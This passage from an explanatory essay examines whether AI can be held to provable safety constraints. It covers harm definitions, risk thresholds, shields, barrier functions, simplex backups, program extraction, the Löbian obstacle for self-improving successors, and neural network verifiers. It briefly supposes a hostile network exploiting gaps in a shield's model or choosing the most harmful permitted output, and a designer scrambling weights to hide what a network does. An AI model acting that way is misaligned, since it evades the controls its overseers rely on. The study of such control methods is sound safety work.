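Both groups regard the flexibility as a strength, and it is useful for finding out why people disagree. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a hospital's software misses a patient's tumour, and they model the dispute between the hospital and the patient's family as a disagreement about the default. But a constraint on an AI needs a default set in advance for every situation the AI might meet, and a complete set of defaults would amount to a theory of what people owe one another.

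### How much risk to allow

A constraint that forbids any chance of causing harm would forbid nearly everything useful, including driving an ambulance and prescribing penicillin.

Richens and colleagues would instead subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ expresses how averse to harm the agent should be. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. Giving it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it scores 0.5, so the doctor should withhold it if λ is above 3. A ban on all risk works like an infinite λ. Under such a ban, 50 in every 100 patients would die of the disease, although only 20 would die if they were all given the treatment.

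An AI can sometimes greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. But some situations have no harmless option. Beckers and colleagues describe someone who must choose which of two children will live. Under their definition, either choice is a strict harm, so an absolute ban on harm would leave no permissible choice.

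A risk threshold gives the AI room to act, but somebody has to choose the number and decide whether it applies to each person or to the whole population. Suppose a plan exposes each of eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. A limit of one in 100,000 per person permits the plan, although about 8,000 people would die. A limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that anybody dies forbids it, along with any plan that exposes everyone to a risk above about one in 80 trillion. Logic alone can't settle which limit is right. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the sequel to Beckers and colleagues' causal analysis, argues that even adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is not always appropriate.

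### Finding the humans

Every definition so far assumes the model has variables for where people are and how they are doing. A real system has to infer these values from sensor data.

A car travelling at 14 metres per second needs 21 metres to stop if its automatic emergency braking reacts after half a second and slows it by 7 metres per second every second. An engineer can prove that the car won't hit a pedestrian standing in its path, provided the brakes get the signal while the pedestrian is at least 21 metres away. The signal comes from a neural network that processes camera images. To prove that the network always sends it in time, the engineer would need a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody has a formula that determines from those numbers whether the image contains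 a human.

*VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for designing and analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A hand-written pedestrian detector would pose the same difficulty as a neural network, because it would need the same specification. The toolkit avoids the problem by specifying what the whole car must do and analysing the car in simulated scenes. This can expose failures, but it doesn't prove that the detector will recognise every real pedestrian.

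The rule for the car can also avoid the word "human" by requiring a safe distance from every solid object. The car will then brake for cardboard boxes, which is a minor drawback. But distance only protects people from collisions, and an AI can also hurt people it never comes near, for instance by changing their prescriptions or emptying their bank accounts. A proof about harm in general would require information about who is affected and how badly. Much of that information would come from trained detectors, which can make errors and would become part of the trusted base.

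### Narrow stand-ins

The credential rule that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested can be exact and needs no perception, because every term refers to data inside the computer. But it is very different from a rule against harm. It admits anyone with a valid credential, however dangerous, and shuts out a paramedic who urgently needs a patient's record but has no account.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He compares software to a car. The engine, like a database, has a simple interface that engineers can describe exactly, but there is no mathematical formula for a good seat. Harm to humans is more like the quality of the seat, which makes "do not harm humans" hard to write as a formal constraint.

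People could combine many stand-ins for "do not harm humans", such as credentials, spending limits and a list of permitted DNA sequences. But as with the tests for dangerous viruses, these would leave open any route to harm that nobody had listed.

### Can AI write the specification?

AI could take over some of the translation from English into logic. Several teams have measured how well it does this on problems whose intended meaning is fairly clear.

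Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked for a formal specification of each. They ran the specifications on official test cases and on inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. Some specifications accepted wrong answers or omitted conditions on the input. Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

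Newer models are much better, at least on textbook mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translation is false because the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but doesn't contain the identity matrix.

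Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced valid Lean for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. A judge rejected 54 of their translations, but AI models reviewed these and found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data.

An AI designing a system would write the specification alongside it, and could copy the system's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement together with a program that might be wrong. For 903 faulty programs, each of three models produced a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful only about a quarter of the time. Most of the other specifications would not have misled anyone, because they were invalid or the faulty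 program failed to meet them. But GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that the faulty program satisfied, and in 27 of them it had copied the program's mistake. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

World models have the same weakness. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing software. These formal models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another example from the paper, an AI translator received the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

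These tasks are easier to grade than a constraint on harm, because contest problems come with test cases and mathematicians mostly agree on what a textbook theorem means. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that a specification of what someone wants can be compared only with the intention in that person's head.

### Auditing the formula

Supporters of explicit specifications reply that people can at least audit a specification, which they can't do with values encoded in a network's weights. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give this reply some support in *claimcheck*, which divides the audit between two AI models. One translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't read the intended meaning into the formula. The other compares the translation with the original requirement.

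The researchers tried this on 3,234 examples in four formal languages. The method was right 88% to 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and faulty statements, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw the requirement and the formula together. It still approved about one in nine faulty Lean statements, which is a high rate if the statement is the one condition that a powerful AI must never break.

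Other auditors have weaknesses too. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) found that AI evaluators often gave definite verdicts when essential information was missing. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes human experts as more reliable but slow. It instead tests a formal statement by checking its logical relations to a set of other theorems, a method that agreed with expert judgments 98.8% of the time. Experts also make mistakes, and *Intent Formalization* describes automated checks that found five bad entries that human labellers had missed.

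An audit of a definition of harm would need test cases as well as translations. Auditors could ask whether the formula permits an AI to kill someone who is about to die, or counts it as harm when a man keeps his golf clubs. Philosophers and computer scientists used cases like these to find the gaps in the definitions above, and Beckers and colleagues argue that such a debate "cannot even be had" until someone makes the causal structure explicit. But auditors can test only the cases they think of, and a powerful AI would also apply the formula in all the others.

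## Can the constraint be built into the architecture?

Once people have settled on a formula, the designer must produce an architecture that obeys it whatever the network learns. In the painkiller pump, one line of code does this by keeping every dose between 0 and 10 milligrams. Most of the more general methods surround the network with ordinary code that can override it, so the proof is about that code and holds for any weights.

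### Correcting each output

Developers can discourage a network from breaking a rule by penalising violations during training. But as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will obey. A projection layer does. It is a final step that replaces any forbidden output with the nearest allowed one. If C(x) is the set of outputs allowed for the input x, and the network proposes y_raw, the formula in *Pinet* (2025) is

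y = the z in C(x) that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖²

Suppose the pump delivers two drugs, and their combined dose must not exceed 10 milligrams. If the network proposes 8 and 6, the layer changes them to 6 and 4, the nearest allowed pair. If it proposes 3 and 4, the layer changes nothing. The limit can also depend on the input, so a lighter patient could have a lower limit.

The projection layer doesn't necessarily make the network less capable. HardNet, which computes the projection with an explicit formula, can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraint if the network is large enough. *CAffNet* (2026) proves the same for its own projection, which handles constraints that are linear in the outputs and change with the input.

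However, Pinet requires the allowed set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. The allowed pairs of doses form a convex set, but the safe positions of a robot arm next to a pillar don't, because the line between two of them may pass through the pillar. *ENFORCE* (2025) lists only two methods that aim to enforce nonlinear equalities and inequalities linking a network's inputs and outputs.

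Another option is to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, which makes the network Lipschitz continuous. If no layer can more than double the distance between two inputs, three layers can increase it at most eightfold. Engineers can enforce such a limit by rescaling each layer's weights.

Suppose the pump's dose can change by at most 0.5 milligrams for each breath per minute, with the other vital signs held fixed. If the pump gives 3 milligrams at 12 breaths a minute, it must give between 2 and 4 at any rate from 10 to 14. One test then limits the dose over a range of inputs, and a small sensor error can change the dose only slightly. But the dose may still be wrong, and the limit can conflict with other rules. If the pump must stop when breathing falls below eight breaths a minute, it can give at most 4 milligrams at 16 breaths, because the dose must fall gradually to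 zero.

Both methods apply only to the current output. The patient with failing kidneys got an overdose from four doses that were each within the limit. To prevent that, the surrounding code has to account for the later effects of an action.

### Shields that plan ahead

A shield is a program that blocks any action after which the system might be unable to avoid a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea for agents that learn by trial and error. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter the tank per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

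An agent could learn to run this tank cheaply, but it might open the valve too late or too early. In three seconds, up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing the valve at low levels is also dangerous, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

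A computer can work out these limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It first marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. Then it also marks as lost any state from which the surroundings can force the game into a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the game in the unmarked states. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

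Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield always enforces the rule, provided the model of the surroundings is right. They also proved that it blocks an action only if the model allows a violation to follow. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or wait for the agent to choose and replace unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent needs no information about the shield. It may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

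The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals or weights, but it does depend on the model of the tank. If a fault sends 5 litres a second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres can cause an overflow within two seconds. The construction treats any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing once such behaviour occurs.

#### Learning the model from data

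Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people seldom know the surroundings as precisely as earlier shields required. Their method uses samples to estimate each of the probabilities, along with a range that very probably contains the true value. The shield then assumes the worst values in those ranges.

It also keeps a budget for the total probability of breaking the rule. If the budget is 1%, an action with up to a 10% chance of leading to a state where the remaining risk is 5% uses up half of it. In the simulated game with the exploding machine, by contrast, a limit on the risk of each action let many small risks add up to a near-certain explosion.

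Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy their shield permits is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and that the shield permits every such policy. In their experiments, agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew, because the ranges narrowed and the shield ruled out fewer policies. Agents could break the rule when the shield used single best estimates instead of ranges. The guarantee holds for the real system with high confidence but not certainty, and only if the samples come from the environment where the agent will act.

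The size of the model is also a problem. Ten water tanks with 100 possible levels each have 10^20 combinations of levels. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers shrink the model by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into parts that computers can solve in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to handle large problems better. Engineers can safely ignore the colour of a water tank, but it is much less clear what they could leave out of a model for "do not harm humans".

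### Safety margins and backup controllers

Cars and robots move continuously, so a list of states describes them badly. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a number h that measures the remaining safety margin, and the system is safe as long as h is at least 0. If a computer checks the system at regular intervals, the rule can be

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the margin may shrink. Take a slow robot that can stop at once, and let h be its distance from a wall. If h is 10 metres and γ is 0.2, the next distance must be at least 8 metres and the one after that at least 6.4. The required distance shrinks by a fifth at each step but never reaches zero, so the robot never hits the wall.

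For a fast car, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance is a better h than the distance alone. A car travelling at 14 metres per second that can slow down by 7 metres per second every second needs 14 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall, it will crash, although the distance is still positive. With the better h, a car 24 metres from the wall has a margin of 10 metres.

Suppose the computer checks ten times a second. At constant speed the car loses 1.4 metres of margin per check, so h falls to 8.6, 7.2 and 5.8, all of which the rule permits. The next value would be 4.4, but the rule requires at least 4.64, so the filter makes the car brake gently. A compliant command always exists, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall, which keeps h constant.

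A filter of this kind can correct commands from any source. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes filters that change a language model's commands to a machine as little as safety permits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites work that put such filters inside language models' planning loops without making the models worse at their tasks. It lists environments whose behaviour changes over time as an open problem. For example, if a wet road makes the brakes only half as strong as the filter's model assumes, the car needs 28 metres to stop. With 24 metres left, it can no longer stop in time, but the filter still calculates a margin of 10 metres.

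*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes pairing a complex, untrusted controller with a simple backup, which is called a simplex design. The design switches controllers instead of adjusting commands, and the backup takes over if two more steps under the complex controller would make recovery impossible.

For the car, the backup is full braking, and the recoverable states are those with a margin of at least 0. Suppose the margin is 2.6 metres and the complex controller would hold the car's speed constant. The margin would be 1.2 metres after one step and −0.2 after two, so the car takes one step, then switches to the backup and stops 1.2 metres from the wall. The complex controller has more freedom than under the barrier rule, which would have made the car start braking much earlier, but the backup has to work at full strength the first time it takes over.

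### What the designs need to know

Each design can guarantee only what it can measure or predict:

| Design | What it must measure | What it must model |
|---|---|---|
| Projection layer | Anything the limit depends on, such as the patient's weight | Nothing beyond the output itself |
| Bounded rate of change | The inputs, to within a known error | How much the inputs can vary between tested points |
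| Shield | Which state of the simplified model the system is in | Everything the surroundings might do next |
| Barrier function | The safety margin, which may combine several quantities | How each command changes the margin |
| Simplex | Whether the backup could still recover | The effect of the next few commands, and the backup's behaviour |

The last three rows are the difficult ones for a constraint on harm in general. A barrier function would need a number for how close people are to being harmed, and a model of how every sentence or payment from the AI would change that number. A simplex design would need a backup that could undo the damage in time. If an AI has persuaded someone to hand over their savings, a backup controller may have no way to reverse that.

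A hostile network can also do anything the constraint permits. With the projection layer, the pump's network cannexceed 10 milligrams, but it can still give each patient the most harmful dose within that limit. With a shield, it can search for gaps in the shield's model to exploit.

### Certificates that AI systems have written

In the plan, the designer supplies both the safeguard and the proof. AI systems have begun to do this for small problems in control engineering, where the proof often takes the form of a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 wherever the system may start and above 0 wherever it must not go. If B can never rise from one step to the next, the system never reaches a forbidden state. (Here low values are safe, the reverse of the convention for h.)

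Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give an example that is easy to check. Two numbers x and y change at every step, with the new x equal to −0.01 times the old y, and the new y equal to 0.01 times the old x. At the start, x is between 0.1 and 0.4 and y is between 0.1 and 0.55. The forbidden region has x between 0.45 and 0.5 and y between 0.6 and 1. The AI proposed

B(x, y) = x² + y² − 0.5

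At the start B is at most −0.0375, and in the forbidden region it is at least 0.0625. Each step divides x² + y² by 10,000, so B never rises. The function can be checked in three lines, although finding it takes some insight.

Taheri and colleagues collected 100 such problems with up to eight variables. In 68 of them, the AI also had to design a controller to make the system safe. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 from a single prompt and 90 as part of a larger system. That system looked up similar solved problems, tested each proposal on 5,000 sample points, and then passed it to SMT solvers, which are programs that search for a counterexample or show that none exists. When a proposal failed, the AI received the violated conditions and any counterexamples and tried again. The ten failures involved complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms, which the solvers couldn't handle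 either.

The checks sometimes replaced difficult functions with approximations. This is a weakness when the designer is untrusted, because a certificate might hold for the approximation but not for the real equations. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original conditions. The people who set the problem fix the equations, the starting region and the forbidden region. The AI proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller, and a program turns these into a list of statements to prove. If the SMT solvers can't settle a statement, an AI agent tries to prove it in Lean. The agent can write the proof but can't alter the statement. An audit rejects any proof that leaves a gap or adds an axiom.

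In one problem, the system started within 0.6 of the origin and had to stay out of a disc further away. The AI proposed a controller and a circle of radius 1 as the barrier. Solvers confirmed that the controller stayed within its limits and that the circle separated the starting region from the disc. It remained to prove that the system always moves inward when it reaches the circle. This statement contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The agent's first two attempts to prove it in Lean failed because of a wrong name and a mismatched argument, and the third passed.

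The system solved 81 of 105 problems, including eight of the ten that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved. It solved 63 on the first attempt, without feedback. Of the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could handle, those tools produced certificates for 19 under their own looser conditions, but only 11 still had a valid certificate under the exact conditions. The new system solved 40 of the 51.

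Specialised training can help even a very small model. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained one with 0.6 billion weights on 100,000 examples. They made each example by choosing a certificate and then constructing a system that it fits. The model solved 61.0% of 1,000 new problems, against 58.7% and 36.4% for two established tools. The better tool was well ahead on problems with two variables, but on those with five it solved 24.3% and the model solved 50.0%. They made the test problems in the same way as the training examples, so each was sure to have a certificate of a familiar kind, which is not guaranteed for real systems.

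Cao and colleagues' system is close to a small version of the plan, since an AI designs a controller and proves it safe under conditions it can't change. But people have to trust more than a proof checker. SMT solvers, which are far bigger programs than Lean's kernel, settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 successes. The problems are also small. Only 25 of the 105 had five or more variables, the controllers were short formulas, and people had already written down the exact equations and the forbidden region. These results are good evidence that AI can find the proof once someone has supplied a model, but little evidence about systems whose surroundings include people.

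### Replacing the network with code

All the designs so far leave the network in place and limit what it can do. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to remove the network by having AI extract what it has learned and rewrite that as a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, made an early attempt in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). They trained small networks on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or finding the sum of the last five entries. They then tried to turn each network into a Python program automatically.

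The networks read a list one item at a time and keep a memory made of decimal numbers. In the network that adds binary numbers, these memories fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to output and the carry. Replacing the decimals with bits let the method list what the network does in every case and search for the shortest formula that fits. The network had learned to add the way children do at school. If the carry is 1 and the next two digits are 1 and 0, for instance, the program outputs 0 and carries 1.

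The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The researchers had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so the method's other 30 failures came from translating the network into a program. In some, the network's memories were too noisy to sort into clusters. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which the method couldn't represent.

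Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to verify that the addition program works for binary numbers of any length, which no test could have shown, though they had to do this by hand. The proof is about the program, so if people run the program and discard the network, the proof still applies even if the translation was unfaithful, although a bad translation would make the program less useful.

Later work has moved on to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to match their structure. The translation is exact if one simplifies a step called layer normalisation. A second stage keeps only the parts that matter, often leaving a short, readable program. However, the networks had learned simple algorithms rather than language. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable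 programs from a "Discrete Transformer".

For real language models, the translations are partial and approximate. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) examines attention heads, the parts that determine which other words a model draws on as it processes each word. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, the largest with 3 billion weights, for about $150 in total. In three of the models, replacing a quarter of the heads with the best-fitting programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

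These replacements turn much less than a quarter of the model into a program, because they replace only the pattern of attention and the rest of the model stays neural. Some heads also do very little. In one of the models, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them. A model that combines Python programs with billions of weights is still about as hard to prove things about as the original.

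An AI could also write a network that is easy to translate. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models chose a network's weights directly, without training it, so that it would play the video game Breakout. The networks written by OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played well and used only 4% and 6% of the available weights, respectively, while a network trained in the usual way used nearly all of them. The researchers suspected that the AI models had first devised a strategy and then converted it into weights.

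To check, they gave Astra's network to other AI agents and asked for the program behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Python code that matched the network in every game state, although it couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself. This is encouraging for the plan because it suggests that a weaker, more trusted AI might translate a stronger one's work. But Astra had no reason to hide how its network worked. The network's most important units switched fully on or off, which made them easy to read. A designer could scramble the weights to hide what a network does, so people would have to reject any network they couldn't translate. Breakout is also a very simple game, and nobody has shown that a network with the abilities of a language model could have such a simple structure.

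### Systems that build their successors

A projection layer offers no protection if the AI can delete it. An AI that can rewrite its own code or build another AI needs a constraint that carries over to the rewritten version or the new AI. One way is to let it make only changes that it has proved acceptable.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out such a system in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a description of its own code and hardware, assumptions about its surroundings, and a goal to maximise. Part of the machine searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

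If the assumptions are right, every change is an improvement by the machine's own standard. But it can be too hard to prove that a useful change is an improvement, so a machine that requires proofs may hardly ever change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, also rewrites itself, but it tests each new version on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof.

Schmidhuber's machine pursues a goal, but a similar scheme could enforce a safety constraint. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. To build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, it must first prove that building the successor is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the first AI has trouble proving this, even though both AIs use the same standard.

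The first AI can't examine each of the successor's future actions, because it doesn't know what they will be. It has to reason in general terms. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, the AI needs another step:

If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

People who trust T accept this readily, but the AI has to prove it within T. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when it can do so. A consistent theory T with a standard amount of arithmetic can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it also proves P itself.

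The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

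If T could prove that its own safety proofs are always right, it would also prove that every action the AI might want to take is safe, including releasing the virus. So a sensible T can't prove this about itself, and the AI can't approve a successor that reasons as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Start with a theory T₀, form T₁ by adding the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and continue in the same way up to T₅. An AI that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored ways to avoid this loss of strength, but found only partial solutions.

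A fixed outside checker avoids part of the problem because no AI has to prove that its own theory is trustworthy. People decide once to trust T and the program that checks proofs in it. Each designer then has to prove something about its successor's code, such as that the projection layer always runs or that no action goes ahead unless the checker has accepted a safety proof for it. These statements are about what a program does, so the designer can prove them in T without proving that T is trustworthy. People reason outside T when they conclude that an action is safe because the checker accepted its proof, and they can do this for every generation without weakening the theory.

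This works only while people keep that decision for themselves. A very capable successor might need a stronger theory, perhaps because it can't prove some useful design safe in T, and someone would then have to judge whether the new axioms are true. If people leave that judgment to the AI, the obstacle returns. People also have to ensure that no successor can run on a computer that doesn't use the checker. The checker would also keep applying the original model of the world, even if a later generation had found ways to cause harm that the model leaves out.

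## What can be proved about a trained network?

A limit that ordinary code enforces, such as the cap on the pump's dose, holds whatever the network's weights are. A proof of what the network will do within that limit has to take into account the particular weights that training produced. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, a verifier tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input for which it doesn't.

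### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network that reads one number, x, and has two units. Each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 2, and people want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. They can't test every x, because there are infinitely many. The simplest alternative is to find bounds for each ReLU over the whole range and combine them. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5.

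The bound is loose because the calculation lets the two units vary separately. In fact the first unit reaches 2 only when x is 2, and then the second unit outputs 1. To keep track of this, split the range at 0 and 1, the points where a unit switches on:

- From −1 to 0, both units are off and f(x) = 0.
- From 0 to 1, only the first unit is on and f(x) = x.
- From 1 to 2, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

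The true range is 0 to 1, which proves the property. Splitting works because fixing which units are on makes the network a linear formula.

Checking every case can become impractical as networks grow. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units may need up to 2^n cases. (The example needs three cases instead of four because the second unit is never on while the first is off.) A network with 300 units could need 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, and a computer that checked a trillion cases a second would take more than 10^70 years to check them all.

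### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University verified real networks from ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units. Each network reads five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value.

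The Reluplex verifier treated the network as a set of linear equations and left open whether each unit was on or off. It split a unit into two cases only when it couldn't make progress otherwise, so it usually avoided checking nearly all of the 10^90 on/off combinations.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The formula

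1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 when "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it is false. A network can check thousands of such clauses at once and add up the results. Proving that the total never reaches the number of clauses then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and many real networks are easier to verify. It still matters if we expect a designer to supply a proof. Anyone can confirm that a network breaks a rule by running it once on a counterexample, but a network that obeys the rule may have no proof of reasonable length. If a short proof of compliance always existed, NP would equal coNP, which is doubtful.

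### Straight lines and selective splitting

The best verifiers today replace each undecided unit with two straight lines, one that is never below its output and one that is never above it. In the example, ReLU(x) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 2 at x = 2, and it never goes above the straight line between those points, which is 2(x + 1)/3. The second unit never goes below the line a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Together these give

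f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − a(x − 1)

If a is 2/3, the x cancels and the bound is 4/3 everywhere. That is below 1.5, so this proves the property without splitting anything. The choice of slope matters, because with a = 0 the bound would be 2, no better than before. Verifiers search for good slopes by making small improvements, much as training does with weights.

Now suppose the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2. The best bound from straight lines is 4/3, which is too high, so the verifier splits the first unit into two cases. If x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. If x is between 0 and 2, the first unit's output is x, and a line of slope 1 for the second unit gives an upper bound of x − (x − 1) = 1. Both values are below 1.2, so one split completes the proof.

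This method is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the case in two and repeats the process on each half. In the worst case, it still has to go through all the combinations. A verifier that stops after the first bound is much faster, but it often returns "unknown" for a property that is true.

Verifiers have become much better at checking the aircraft networks. Reluplex took between seconds and days for each property, and some runs didn't finish. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

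### What the best verifiers can settle

Researchers have held this competition every year since 2020. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost and usually allow six hours in total for each group of questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers on 16 groups of questions in the main track. A year later there were 13 verifiers and 24 groups.

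The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights | What must hold | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about the scores for each instruction | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
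| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Everything in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same, with changes of several sizes | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | The same, with very small changes | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
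| VGGNet16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to one pixel up to all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% figure overstates how advanced the field is. Almost a third of the questions were about the tiny sentence classifiers, and the teams themselves vote on which groups of questions go into the main track. But the people who set the questions about photos and vision transformers removed the easiest ones.

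The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table easily, partly because some of the questions allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many weights but are harder to verify, because their attention steps multiply uncertain quantities together, and straight lines approximate those products badly.

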